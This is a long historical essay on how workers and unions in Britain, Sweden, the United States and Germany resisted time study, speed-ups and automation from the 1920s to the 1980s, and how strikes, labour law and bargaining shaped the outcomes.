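Between 1929 and 1939 the British Ministry of Labour heard of 36 strikes and other stoppages against the Bedaux system. Kreis found reliable information on the length of 28 of them, which lasted twenty days on average. Twelve lasted between thirty and sixty days. Two lasted more than four months, at the engineering firm Boulton & Paul in 1931 and at the wire makers Richard Johnson & Nephew in 1934. The average presumably excludes these two, because it would otherwise have to be higher. Most of the strikes began over time studies,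 and communists helped to stir up opposition in some places.

Many workers couldn't work out their own pay and suspected that their employer was cheating them. They expected the firm to get rid of anyone who regularly fell below 60. Some also disliked the system's effect on the people around them. A twenty-year-old in an East London factory told the *Daily Express* in 1937 that the system was all right in some ways, but that they now worked so fast that they were always quarrelling over little things.

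Managers and foremen resisted too, because the engineers took over decisions that had been theirs. Kreis calls this sabotage, but it seems to have consisted largely of showing that the engineers' careful studies were wrong. He doesn't say how many such cases there were. The pay rule gave supervisors a reason to cooperate, since they received part of the 25% that didn't go to the workers. The head of a British firm who wanted the system could also overrule a foreman, whereas in Gastev's case the directors themselves had opposed it.

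In a 1933 inquiry, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, dismissed the B as unsound because nobody knew how to measure physical and mental effort scientifically under changing conditions. The TUC described several cases in which unions had opposed the system and won concessions, but reported that even there the workers felt no enthusiasm for it. According to Kreis, it advised members to fight the system and, where they couldn't defeat it, to get it modified.

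In practice the second half of this advice mattered more. *Scientific management at work* (Weatherburn, 2014) finds that the leaders of the TUC and of the big transport workers' union came to terms with Bedaux in the early 1930s, while the engineers' union and the Communist Party opposed the system more loudly. The government stayed out of the argument. In November 1937 an MP asked the Minister of Labour whether he had investigated the system or knew how many factories used it. According to Hansard (1937), he had not investigated it and had no figures, though his officials had helped with a number of disputes.

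### The B changes its name

British firms kept taking up the system. Kreis lists 30 new clients in 1931, the year of the Boulton & Paul strike, and 29 in 1932. The yearly number fell to 11 in 1936, then recovered and reached 44 in 1947.

The company did change how it presented itself. In April 1938 it sent an engineer to Joseph Lucas, a maker of car parts, with instructions not to mention the name Bedaux, for the sake of labour relations. The name had just become even more embarrassing because Bedaux had been arranging an American tour for the Duke and Duchess of Windsor, and American unions had denounced the tour. In the factories the Bedaux Office became the Bonus and Control Office, the B hour became "performance", and the B became the "allowed minute" or the "point". Other firms had their own versions of the B. Weatherburn lists the Rowntree Mark, the Mander Work Unit and the Standard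 Minute of Imperial Chemical Industries.

By the late 1930s union pressure had also raised the workers' share of the bonus in Britain from 75% to 100%. American workers mostly had to wait until the 1950s for this. The full bonus raised the pay of the woman producing 80 Bs on a base rate of 12 pence from 15 pence an hour to 16. Her employer had already been paying the extra penny to supervisors and other workers, so the concession cost it nothing if it redirected the money. The man who had gone from 40 Bs to 70 now got 16.7% more pay for 75% more output. A lower norm, or an easier rating of the job, would have helped him more. Kilner says that workers who resisted sometimes won easier ratings, after the engineers had carried out a face-saving "investigation".

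During the Second World War the government used Imperial Chemical Industries' version of the B in the factories that filled shells and bombs. In 1948 the Labour government, which the unions had helped to create, set up the British Institute of Management. Weatherburn counts this as an official endorsement of work measurement.

### Why the strikes changed the terms but not the outcome

Whitston (1995), in *Scientific management practice in Britain*, concludes that resistance modified the reorganisation of work but could not prevent it. One reason may be that most clients had no stoppages. Kreis's yearly list has 218 new British clients between 1929 and 1939, against 36 stoppages. Even if every stoppage was at a different firm, about five clients in six had none, or about four in five on his lower count of firms. A strike put pressure on one employer, and the engineers could go and work for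 another. If the strikers won, their employer still had to compete with firms that had used the system to cut costs.

Concessions also cost employers little. An employer whose workers had raised their output by half could pay a better bonus, rename the unit or let a union man check the pay sheets. Many strikers had families to feed and little prospect of other work in the 1930s, so they had good reason to accept such offers. And nobody in Britain could stop funding for time study, as Congress had done at the American arsenals.

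Sweden provides a test of whether a national strike could do better than local ones. The number of Swedish metal factories using time studies rose from 27 in 1930 to at least 213 by 1943, when the studies determined about three-quarters of the piece rates at firms in the employers' association. Workers at Separator had been trying to keep up with time study since the start. When time-study men covered the wall clocks with cloths, one union branch bought clocks to lend to its members. Other branches ran evening classes in reading time studies and kept their own files of results to use in bargaining with management.

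In February 1945 the metalworkers' union called 123,000 workers out on strike, and they stayed out for five months. Mirsafian writes that wages were the main issue, but time study was among the most important grievances, and the employers had refused even to discuss it. The strikers didn't get back the wages they had lost since 1939, but they won a right to complete information on how employers carried out time studies and calculated piece rates, and a joint committee to settle disputes. In 1948 the national union federation and the employers extended much the same arrangement to the rest of industry.

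This was far more than any British strike against Bedaux had achieved, and because the agreement was national, local branches didn't have to win it factory by factory. Yet it didn't stop time study, and the union leaders hadn't meant it to. Swedish unions had accepted piecework and the employer's right to manage in 1906, and by the 1940s their leaders believed that higher productivity would pay for higher wages. In the 1948 agreement the federation even agreed to promote work studies. Engineers at Separator kept timing the men, but the men who had bought their own clocks could now ask for the engineers' figures.

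## Speed-up, union recognition and labour law in the United States, 1929 to 1950

The Swedish metalworkers who struck in 1945 belonged to a national union that their employers had long recognised. In 1929 very few American cotton or car workers had a union, and their employers intended to keep unions out. By 1950 the car workers had long contracts, high wages and the backing of a federal law. The cotton workers had struck earlier and in greater numbers, but most had gained very little.

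### The stretch-out

Most speed-ups make a worker do the same task faster, but in the 1920s the owners of southern cotton mills, facing falling demand after the war, mainly gave each worker more machines to watch. Workers called this the stretch-out. According to The American Promise's *Textile Workers Strike for Better Wages and Working Conditions*, a mill worker who tended thirty looms in 1920 had ninety or more by 1929. Much of the job was restarting looms that had stopped, for instance because a thread had broken. If each loom stops once an hour, a worker with 30 looms has to restart one every two minutes, and a worker with 90 has to restart one every 40 seconds. The owners had also bought better machinery, so the worker of 1929 wasn't necessarily working three times as hard.

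UNC Libraries notes that the official name for the stretch-out was scientific management. The American Historical Association (2017) reports that mill owners hired efficiency consultants, installed devices that counted each worker's output, and tied wages to a rate that only the most skilled could reach. Starting in March 1929, workers in Tennessee and the Carolinas struck against these changes. Workers in a few places won shorter hours, but most of the strikes failed. Mill owners had warehouses full of unsold cloth, so they could wait until the strikers ran out of food and credit.

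In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let each industry draw up its own code on prices, wages and hours and promised workers the right to organise. The large cotton employers' association wrote the labour standards for cotton, which set a 40-hour week with a minimum wage of $12 in the South, but no effective limit on how many machines a worker had to run.

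Southern Exposure's *Would You Let Us Starve To Death* (1987) prints letters that mill workers sent to Roosevelt and other officials. A 19-year-old spinner in Columbia, South Carolina, wrote that she had been running nine "sides" of spinning frames and earning $4.65 for a 50-hour week, or 9.3 cents an hour. The new minimum wage of 30 cents an hour gave her mill a reason to have each spinner run still more sides. The mill decided to keep only those who could do $12 worth of work in a week, which seems to have meant running 16 sides. It gave her nine sides to the other spinners and moved her to a cleaning job, unpaid while she learned it.

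Another letter described a strike in February 1934 at the American Spinning Company in Greenville, in the same state. The strikers wanted a different superintendent, an end to the stretch-out, and the removal of the "minute man", apparently the time-study man. They didn't ask for more money. The writer said that people now did as much in eight hours as they used to do in twelve.

### The textile strike of 1934

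Mill workers trusted what Roosevelt had said about organising, and membership of the United Textile Workers rose from 15,000 in early 1933 to 270,000 by August 1934, according to Southern Exposure. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *General Textile Strike of 1934* gives a figure above 300,000. Workers sent their complaints to a board that the mill owners controlled, and it repeatedly refused to act. In July about 20,000 workers in Alabama walked out without waiting for the national union. They wanted $12 for a 30-hour week, an end to the stretch-out, union recognition, and the return of workers fired for union activity. The union's reluctant leaders then called a national strike from 1 September.

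At the strike's height, some 400,000 people from New England to the Deep South had stopped work. Pickets drove between mills in convoys called flying squadrons and shut dozens of mills down. The strike's leader, Francis Gorman, concentrated on calling out the loom-fixers, whom Time described as irreplaceable. This was an intelligent use of structural power, but the mills could withstand a few weeks' closure, and the big employers had already been trying to reduce the industry's output.

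The mills' allies used force. On 6 September management sympathisers in Honea Path, South Carolina, shot and killed six pickets. The governors of both Carolinas and Georgia called out the National Guard, and mills began to reopen under its protection. Georgia's governor, Eugene Talmadge, had promised that peaceful strikers would have a friend in office, and one striker from Hogansville had spent money and lent a car to help elect him. On 15 September, three days after winning a primary by a landslide, Talmadge ordered the Guard to round up strikers as vagrants. Guardsmen took the Hogansville striker and a daughter to a detention camp in Atlanta.

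*Executive Order 6840* (Roosevelt, 1934) had set up a board of inquiry under John Winant, the governor of New Hampshire. Gorman used its report to end the strike after three weeks and called the result an overwhelming victory. As Time pointed out, the board had found it "not feasible at this time to evolve any general formulas" for limiting the stretch-out, and it had rejected general recognition of the union. The board persuaded Roosevelt to replace the industry's own labour board with an impartial one. On the remaining issues, Roosevelt, in *Statement on the Receipt of a Report on the Cotton Textile Strike*, hoped for the industry's good will. About 80,000 southern strikers returned to find their mills closed or not hiring. Many also lost their company houses, and employers across the region blacklisted them.

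### The sit-down at Flint

Car workers also complained about the pace of work, which in their plants was enforced by a conveyor. When sales recovered from 1933, the car companies ran their lines faster to restore profits. In American Heritage's *Shut the Goddam Plant!*, the wife of a worker in Flint, Michigan, says her husband came home exhausted and shook all over in bed at night. Long service gave no protection when the companies laid men off or called them back, so a man who couldn't keep up or who complained had good reason to fear for his job.

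General Motors, the largest manufacturer in the world, sold more than 43% of American cars and had never bargained with a serious union. Between 1934 and mid-1936 it paid $994,000 to at least fourteen detective agencies to find union sympathisers so that it could fire them. In June 1936 the United Automobile Workers (UAW) had only 150 paid-up members in the company's Flint factories. Small successes helped it grow. In November, the company fired three welders at the Fisher Body Number One plant after a brief stoppage. The Labor History Resource Project records that 700 men sat down in protest, and the company rehired the three the same day. By late December about a tenth of the company's 47,000 Flint workers had joined the union, mostly in secret.

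On 30 December workers at Fisher One learned that the company was loading stamping dies onto railway cars to move them out of Flint. A die is a heavy steel form that presses sheet metal into a particular body panel, and a factory can't make a car without the dies for its panels. The men went back in after their dinner break, stopped work and stayed beside the machines. Others occupied the smaller Fisher Two plant, and workers had shut a Fisher plant in Cleveland two days earlier.

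General Motors had 69 car plants in 35 cities, but its Fisher division made the bodies for all its Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. Stopping Fisher's two plants in Flint and its one in Cleveland could halt three-quarters of the company's car production. Other plants closed as parts ran out or as their own workers struck, and in all 136,000 men were idle. The strikers needed very few people to keep a plant stopped. Fisher One had more than a thousand men inside at times and only ninety at others, and Fisher Two at one point had seventeen. The company had planned to make 224,000 cars in January but made about 60,000, and it made 151 in the first ten days of February.

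The sit-down put the strikers in a much stronger position than an ordinary picket line would have. In 1930 mounted police had ridden down pickets outside Fisher One, and the company had fired the strike's leaders. With men inside the plant, the company couldn't bring in strikebreakers, and anyone who tried to remove the strikers by force risked wrecking expensive machinery. On 11 January police attacked Fisher Two with tear gas and then gunfire, wounding thirteen people, but the strikers drove them off with fire hoses and steel door hinges. On 1 February the union let company spies overhear that it planned to seize one Chevrolet plant. While the guards rushed there, it took the plant that made every Chevrolet engine.

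### Why the governor did not clear the plants

Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, had run with strong union support, and the UAW had timed the strike for the week he took office. After the fighting on 11 January he sent in the National Guard, but he used it to keep the two sides apart. It eventually had more than 3,000 men in Flint. Murphy thought the sit-down violated the company's property rights, but he also believed workers had a right to organise. Bunk's *Organized Labor Took a Huge Step Forward When GM Workers Sat Down* reports that he demanded that General Motors turn the heating back on and ordered the state welfare department to provide food aid.

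The company went to court to have the strikers removed. One judge ordered them out the same day, but the union then revealed that he owned General Motors shares worth almost $220,000, and his order had no effect. A second judge gave the union 24 hours to leave and threatened it with a $15 million fine. Murphy now had a legal duty to enforce the order, but he said he wouldn't go down in history as "Bloody Murphy" and pressed both sides to settle. He also put pressure on the union by hinting that he might have the Guard cut off the strikers' food unless it made concessions.

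The strike ended on 11 February 1937, after 44 days. General Motors agreed to take back all the strikers without penalty and to start bargaining. The agreement, reproduced in Virginia Tech's *Which Side Are You On?*, recognised the UAW only on behalf of its own members. In a letter to Murphy that accompanied it, printed in Time's *Peace & Automobiles*, the company promised not to bargain with any rival group in the struck plants for six months. The promise covered 17 plants according to American Heritage, or 20 according to a press report of the time, Papers Past's *Terms of Settlement*. The company also offered wage increases worth $25 million, according to CBS News.

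The settlement left the speed-up, a major cause of the strike, for later talks. A fuller agreement in March set up a grievance procedure and called for time studies that were fair and suited the capacities of a normal worker. Local managers kept the authority to settle such questions. The union now had a representative who could argue about a standard, but the company still set it.

### Disruption or political allies?

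One explanation for what American workers won in the 1930s is disruption. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward popularised this view, arguing that poor people gain most when they bring institutions to a halt and least when they put their energy into building organisations. The other explanation is labour's alliance with the Democratic Party. Taillon (2017), in *Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (USA)*, cites the historian David Brody's judgement that American workers could not hope to win union recognition without state intervention. Unions grew by about 70% between 1917 and 1920, with federal support during the war. They lost some 1.5 million members after that support ended, even though more than four million people struck in 1919.

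The disruption argument fits both the 1934 textile strike and the Flint strike if disruption means how badly a stoppage hurts the employer, more than how many people are on strike. Judged by the number of strikers, the textile workers should have won easily, but about half the industry kept working and each mill could reopen separately. At Flint, a few hundred men stopped a company that was highly profitable, had plenty of customers and could get its car bodies from nowhere else.

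Political allies also mattered, although supporting a politician did not guarantee his help. Talmadge and Roosevelt both had union support. But many southern mill owners were leaders of the Democratic Party in their states, and Roosevelt needed conservative southern Democrats to pass his laws in Congress. The textile workers belonged to the same coalition as their employers and had much less influence in it. In Michigan, by contrast, Murphy had campaigned as a friend of the labour movement, and General Motors' executives loathed the New Deal.

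I doubt that the threat of disruption fully explains Murphy's restraint. An assault would have wrecked the plants, but he could more safely have surrounded the buildings with troops and let the strikers go hungry. For most of the strike he did the opposite. Without the occupation, though, his sympathy would probably not have achieved much. General Motors had ignored the new federal labour law for a year and a half, even after Roosevelt's landslide in November 1936, and began serious bargaining only when it had almost stopped making cars.

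The two strikes suggest that, to win, the car workers needed both the power to stop production and a governor who wouldn't break the strike. The textile workers had limited power to stop production and faced hostile governors. But two strikes in different industries and regions can't settle the question.

### What the new laws required

General Motors had ignored the National Labor Relations Act of July 1935, usually called the Wagner Act after its sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner. The act gave most private-sector employees the right to organise, bargain collectively and strike. It barred employers from spying on or threatening union supporters, firing them for joining, setting up company-controlled unions, or refusing to bargain with a union that a majority had chosen. A three-member National Labor Relations Board ran elections and could order an employer to reinstate a worker with back pay,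 though it needed a federal court to enforce its orders. The act did not cover farm and domestic workers.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 required employers to bargain over wages, hours and "other conditions of employment", but not to agree. A company could listen to the union's case on line speed, reject it and carry on. The act protected workers as they built associational power, but their gains from bargaining still depended on what they could threaten to do.

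Many employers expected the Supreme Court to strike the act down, as it had struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act in May 1935. In April 1937, two months after Flint, the Court upheld the act by five votes to four in a case against the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin, which had fired union men at a Pennsylvania mill. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and the majority reasoned that a strike at such a large, integrated company would immediately disrupt that commerce. So workers' ability to stop production was part of the legal basis for their right to organise. Historians still disagree about how far the sit-downs, Roosevelt's re-election and his plan to add justices to the Court influenced the decision.

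The Court was much less generous about how workers could strike. In Mackay Radio, in 1938, it said that an employer could keep replacements hired during a strike over pay or conditions, as long as it hadn't provoked the strike by breaking the law. In 1939 it ruled against workers who had occupied the Fansteel metal plant near Chicago in 1937. Fansteel had broken the Wagner Act by refusing to bargain, but the Court held that it could fire the men for seizing its property and that the board could not make it take them back. Employers could now use the courts against a sit-down as well as fire the strikers.

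The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 regulated pay and hours but not the pace of work. It set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, to rise to 40 cents by 1945, and required time-and-a-half pay beyond 44 hours a week, a limit that fell to 40 hours in 1940. It also banned most child labour in the production of goods sold across state lines. It excluded farm workers and many others. An employer who needed more output than a 40-hour week produced could pay the overtime rate for extra hours, or could make people work faster and pay nothing extra. The spinner in Columbia had described much the same problem five years earlier.

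### Union membership and inequality

The usual figures for union membership come from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, which relied on what the unions reported. As a share of workers outside farming, they run as follows:

| Year | Union members |
|---|---|
| 1930 | 11.6% |
| 1933 | 11.3% |
| 1936 | 13.7% |
| 1937 | 22.6% |
| 1939 | 28.6% |
| 1945 | 35.5% |
| 1950 | 31.5% |
| 1954 | 34.7% |

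The unions had good reason to exaggerate their membership, because from the mid-1930s the old American Federation of Labor was competing for members with the new Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), to which the UAW belonged. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, report that the CIO privately concluded in 1942 that its official membership figure was double the true number. They built an independent measure of membership from more than 500 opinion surveys, mostly by Gallup, with over 980,000 respondents between 1936 and 1986. Gallup usually asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Early Gallup samples had too few southerners, black people and poorly educated people, so Farber and colleagues gave these groups more weight.

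In these surveys, between 11% and 15% of households had a union member from 1937 to 1940, with almost no net growth. Workers who lost their jobs in the recession of 1937–38 may have stopped paying dues and told Gallup that they weren't members, while their unions still counted them. The share of households with a member then roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945, partly because of a deal with the government. Unions had promised not to strike, and in return the government let them enrol new workers automatically at firms with defence contracts and take dues from their pay. Some of these workers may not have known that they had joined.

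Farber and colleagues then asked how much unions contributed to the fall in income inequality. Union households earned 10% to 20% more than similar non-union households, and in the 1950s and 1960s they were clearly less educated than average. Unions were therefore raising the incomes of people who would otherwise have earned less.

To measure this, they compared the actual distribution of income with an imaginary one in which nobody had joined a union. They constructed the imaginary one by weighting the households without a union member to match the whole population in age, race, education and state. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if one household has all of it. The coefficient fell by 0.0526 between 1936 and 1968, and by this method unions accounted for 0.0125 of the fall, or 24%. The method assumes that nothing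 else about union households explains their higher incomes, and that unions don't affect anyone else's pay. Two other methods don't need the second assumption. The unions' share of the fall was 35% in a comparison of national figures over time, and 14% to 17% in a comparison between states.

None of this proves that unions caused the change, since a booming economy could have produced both union growth and lower inequality. Farber and colleagues therefore looked at states where the Wagner Act or wartime defence contracts had given unions an unusually large boost. In those states, a ten-percentage-point rise in union membership went with a fall of about six points in the richest tenth's share of income. War work may have raised unskilled workers' wages for reasons unrelated to unions, but defence spending during the Korean War, when the government wasn't promoting unions, neither raised membership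 nor reduced inequality. Farber and colleagues warn against applying their result to other periods.

They also found that the states where unions gained most had been unusually strike-prone since at least 1914. Most of the earlier strikes failed, and strikes began to produce lasting union membership only after 1935, when the federal government briefly took the unions' side. This supports Brody and also suggests that federal backing helped unions most where workers were already willing to strike.

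### What the unions conceded

Car companies that had to bargain with a union limited its influence through management-rights clauses, which list the decisions that remain the employer's alone. The General Motors clause covered what to make, where to make it, production schedules and the methods of manufacture. The company could also hire, promote and discipline workers, though it needed good cause to discipline them and the union could challenge its decisions. From 1940, an outside umpire could rule on disputes over most of the contract, but not on how much work a job should require. The union kept a right to strike over that question while the contract was in force.

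Walter Reuther, who led the UAW's General Motors department, tried to win the union a say in a much larger decision, the price of cars. In November 1945 he took the company's workers out on strike for a 30% rise without any increase in car prices. If General Motors said it couldn't afford this, he wanted it to open its books to prove it. The company treated the demand as an attack on its right to manage. After 113 days the union settled for a rise of 18.5 cents an hour, roughly a sixth of the old wage. It got no say over prices and no look at the books, even though *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* puts its membership at about 900,000 in this period.

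Foremen were organising as well. They had already lost much of their authority, and during the war some of the men under them earned more than they did, thanks to overtime. In 1941 foremen at Ford founded the Foreman's Association of America, which had some 30,000 members at its height. This alarmed employers, because foremen made sure everyone else kept to the pace. A unionised foreman might side with the workers over a disputed standard, and if foremen struck, no one would be left to run the shop.

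In March 1947, in a case involving the carmaker Packard, the Supreme Court confirmed that foremen were employees with rights under the Wagner Act. Three months later Congress, now with a Republican majority, took those rights away by passing the Taft-Hartley Act over President Truman's veto. Foremen could still join a union, but an employer no longer had to recognise it and could fire them for belonging. Ford had already ended its agreement with the foremen's association. The association's strike there failed that summer, and it soon faded away.

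The same act banned the closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members, and let states forbid contracts that required workers to join the union after being hired. It also outlawed most strikes and boycotts aimed at a firm other than the workers' own employer. Congress, under a new majority, had cut back the institutional power that the Wagner Act gave workers only twelve years earlier.

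In May 1950 General Motors and the UAW signed a five-year contract that *Fortune* magazine called the Treaty of Detroit. Workers got pensions, help with health insurance, wages that rose with the cost of living, and a further raise each year to reflect growing productivity. In return, the union could not strike over pay during those five years. *Fortune* thought General Motors had a bargain, because it could again plan its production, model changes and investment years ahead. The contract was also a great improvement for car workers who remembered the layoffs of the early 1930s. But the annual productivity raise gave the union a reason to accept new machines and methods, and the company continued to make the decisions about them.

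Workers in the southern mills had much less to bargain with. Wood (2012) finds that the stretch-out returned with the recession of late 1948, and that the textile union was both unable and unwilling to prevent it.

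## Bargaining over pace, machines and computers, 1950 to 1990

The UAW's 1950 contract with General Motors left the union free to strike over how much work a job required, and car workers kept using that right for decades. British workers under the Bedaux system never had a right as strong. But the UAW's right covered only the pace of a job, and managers still decided which machines to buy.

### A disputed standard at General Motors

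According to *Impartial Umpireships*, which Alexander wrote after serving as the company and union's umpire from 1948 to 1954, the union kept this right when it promised in 1940 not to strike over anything the umpire could decide. It could still strike over questions outside his power, including pace, once it had gone through the earlier stages of complaint and given notice.

General Motors had 170 stoppages between February and June 1937 alone, and it badly wanted fewer strikes. But it had declared in 1935 that it would not let an outsider rule on any question where a compromise might harm the business in the long run. According to Alexander's reconstruction, the union asked in 1940 for an umpire with wider powers, and the company refused. The company seems to have preferred an occasional strike about the pace of work to a binding decision on it by an outsider.

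A worker who thought his job involved too much work complained first to the foreman. If that failed, the union's committeeman examined the job, and the foreman or the time-study man had to give him the facts. If they still disagreed, they re-examined the operation together on the line. A later version of the contract, from the UAW (2015), gives the supervisor up to ten working days to answer and the union three to appeal. The two sides then meet within three days, and senior managers reply within five more. A case can therefore take 21 working days, or about a month, to reach the union's regional officials, and the worker has to keep doing the job in the meantime.

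When the two sides settle, they sign a record of the job that includes the line speed and, in assembly plants, the mix of models. If the record left out the mix, a company could add work without raising the line speed. Suppose a line produces one car every 60 seconds, and a worker needs 50 seconds for a basic car and 70 for one with extra equipment. If 30% of the cars have the extras, he needs 56 seconds on average and can keep up. If the share rises to 60%, he needs 62 seconds and falls behind, even though the line speed hasn't changed.

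A union could also have its own time-study specialist re-time a job, but companies tried to limit this. In a 1964 dispute, *Beckley Manufacturing Corp. v. Local Union 2011*, the contract allowed "an authorized Union time study man" to check a disputed rate. The union also wanted someone present when the company re-timed the job, and the company objected that this would change the contract. A second timing seldom matched the first exactly. In some industries an arbitrator could take his own time study, and the parties commonly agreed to ignore differences of five or ten per cent.

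If talks failed, the national union had to authorise a strike, and its leaders would not call one over every overloaded job. Walter Reuther had warned in 1940 that stopping one plant would affect sixty others. The leaders also screened grievances on other subjects strictly. Between 1950 and 1958 the union's regional directors appealed about 10,800 of these to the umpire, but the union dropped about 55% of them before anyone scheduled a hearing, and the umpire decided only 4%.

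### Lordstown

The best-known strike over standards took place at Lordstown, Ohio, where General Motors had opened a huge complex in 1966. According to LaborPress, the company's assembly division reorganised the plant in 1971 to build a small car, the Chevrolet Vega. It cut more than 500 jobs and set the line at 101 cars an hour, which gave each worker 36 seconds per car when most American lines allowed about a minute. A 22-year-old in the paint shop told the writer Barbara Garson that the new managers had taken away "the time to scratch your nose".

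Workers who couldn't finish in 36 seconds let cars go by incomplete. Managers responded with more than 1,000 disciplinary layoffs, and the workers filed grievances, usually put at about 5,000. The New York Review of Books reported that the company accused workers of damaging paint, upholstery and controls, and offered $5,000 for information about a fire in the line's electrical equipment. In early February 1972, 97% of those voting authorised a strike. The strike began in March and lasted about three weeks.

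General Motors agreed to bring back many of the workers it had laid off and to drop much of the discipline, but it didn't slow the line. Herman's *In the heart of the heart of the country*, a radical account of the strike, argues that the union helped management to modernise the plant further, and blames the union for keeping the Lordstown strikers apart from other car workers on strike in Ohio. He is right that the company kept its authority over the speed. But the strikers did get relief from the extra work, because with more people on a line at the same speed, each had less to do in his 36 seconds. Many of them also hated the monotony of the job, and the contract gave them no way to bargain over that.

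### The dockworkers' sale of their rules

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had far more control over their work than anyone at Lordstown, because their union had spent a quarter of a century enforcing rules about how to do it. The rules limited the sling load, the amount of cargo a ship's gear lifts at once, and set the number of men in a gang. Some required men to handle the same cargo twice, for example by taking boxes off a lorry driver's pallet, putting them on the dock and then loading them onto another pallet. By the late 1950s employers wanted to use forklifts and containers, which made many of these men unnecessary.

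According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Harry Bridges and other leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union believed they could resist the machines for a while but would eventually face a showdown. They decided to give up their work rules while employers would still pay for them. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended the restrictions on sling loads, gang sizes and multiple handling, and let employers change methods and use labour-saving devices. In return, the workers got benefits to "protect them against the impact of the machines", a phrase quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*.

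The employers paid $29 million in total: $1.5 million into a fund the year before, then $5 million a year for five and a half years. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks could collect $7,920. The employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered man because of the new methods, and to guarantee his weekly earnings if the machines left him short of work. FoundSF puts the industry's savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, so the $29 million was about 15% of what the employers saved. That was a very good deal for the employers, even though the dockworkers also got wage increases.

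Air Freight News quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director during the talks, who concluded in 1979 that dockworkers had mostly accepted the new machinery, partly because it made the work easier. Trade with Asia was also growing quickly, so there was more cargo to handle. But the guarantees protected only the men registered at the time, not people who might have worked on the docks later. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike, chiefly over the mechanised handling of freight, and closed the ports for 134 days. They had already bargained away the old rules, but they could still stop ships because the employers needed people to run the new equipment.

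### Who programs the machine tool

Machinists had fewer written rules to bargain away, because their control came mainly from knowing how to cut metal. After the Second World War, engineers worked on two ways to automate the cutting. In record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements on tape, and the machine then repeats them. In numerical control, a programmer calculates the cutting tool's path from the drawing and puts it on the tape as numbers. An operator still has to load and watch the machine, but doesn't necessarily need the skill to make the part.

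The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control won partly because managers wanted to take production decisions away from machinists. He shows that the US Air Force created the market for it. The military spent $62 million developing the technology between 1949 and 1959, and it was too expensive for most small firms. General Electric had tried record-playback, which relied on a skilled worker to make the recording. Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* reports that managers there, who had recently been through the 1946 strike, the largest in the company's history, considered this reliance a defect. Promoters sold numerical control as a system of management as well as a way to cut metal. Noble also cites the sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed the larger shops using numerical control in the late 1960s and found that planning and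 control had moved dramatically from the shop floor to the office.

Noble's critics doubted that this was typical. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that big aerospace shops like those Noble studied had fewer than 10% of the machines in use. He said numerical control made the work more skilled in the small job shops that had most of the others. The journalist James Fallows, writing in the same publication, admired Noble's history but thought Noble had overstated the case by implying that automation almost inevitably robs workers of skill. Another objection is that record-playback can copy only what a machinist can first make by hand, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves too complicated for that.

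Noble makes a good case that managers at General Electric disliked depending on machinists, but the Air Force would probably have needed something like numerical control anyway. The effect on machinists depended on who did the programming. A job shop could teach its machinists to program, while an aerospace firm could put programmers in an office and tell the machinists not to touch the tape. Noble found that numerically controlled machines didn't run themselves, so employers still needed people on the floor who could notice a bad cut.

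### Decisions and effects in American law

An American union could ask that machinists do the programming, but the employer might not have to discuss the request. It was unclear whether the National Labor Relations Act required employers to bargain over business decisions that would put people out of work.

In 1959 the manufacturer Fibreboard dismissed the maintenance workers at its plant in Emeryville, California, and hired a contractor to do the same work there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that it should have bargained with the union first. The company had only replaced one group of workers with another to save on labour costs, without investing in anything or changing its products. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He thought an employer had no duty to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", and one of his examples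 was buying labour-saving machinery.

The Court moved towards Stewart's view in 1981. First National Maintenance, a cleaning company, had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed the 35 people who worked there, who had recently voted for a union. The Court held that the company didn't have to bargain over the decision to stop the work, because the burden on the business outweighed the likely benefit of talks. It did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to be meaningful. The Court said it was not ruling on automation, so Stewart's opinion did not become a general rule on machines.

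If a firm decides to replace forty welders with robots and must bargain only over the effects of that decision, the union can ask for retraining and severance pay, but it has no legal right to propose keeping the welders at lower cost. The union also has little leverage, because the employer will soon no longer need the workers who might strike. St. Antoine told a 1985 symposium, in *The Collective Bargaining Process*, that the right to bargain had become "markedly compressed" in recent years. The dockworkers had done better in 1960 because their employers needed the union's consent to change the rules.

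### The German works council's consent

In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act of 1972 requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing or using technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (juris translation). For example, if the council objects to counters that record each time a press stops, the factory may not switch them on.

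Either side can then call in a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on a neutral chair, or the labour court chooses one if they can't agree. The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote, which usually decides the outcome. The committee's ruling counts as an agreement between the two sides. The employer pays the costs, which gives it a reason to settle earlier. A council can therefore delay the counters and demand conditions, but it can't be sure of keeping the counters out. It also can't call a strike over them, because the act forbids industrial action between the council and the employer.

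During a dispute, the German employer has to do without the new device until it has an agreement or a ruling. This is nearly the reverse of the rule at General Motors, where the worker had to keep to the company's standard while his union argued about it. The German act gives councils the same power over piece and bonus rates, so an employer can't set a worker's bonus from a time study alone. But the employer only has to inform and consult the council about new machinery itself, so a council can stop a firm from using a lathe to monitor its operator but has no general power to stop the firm from buying the lathe.

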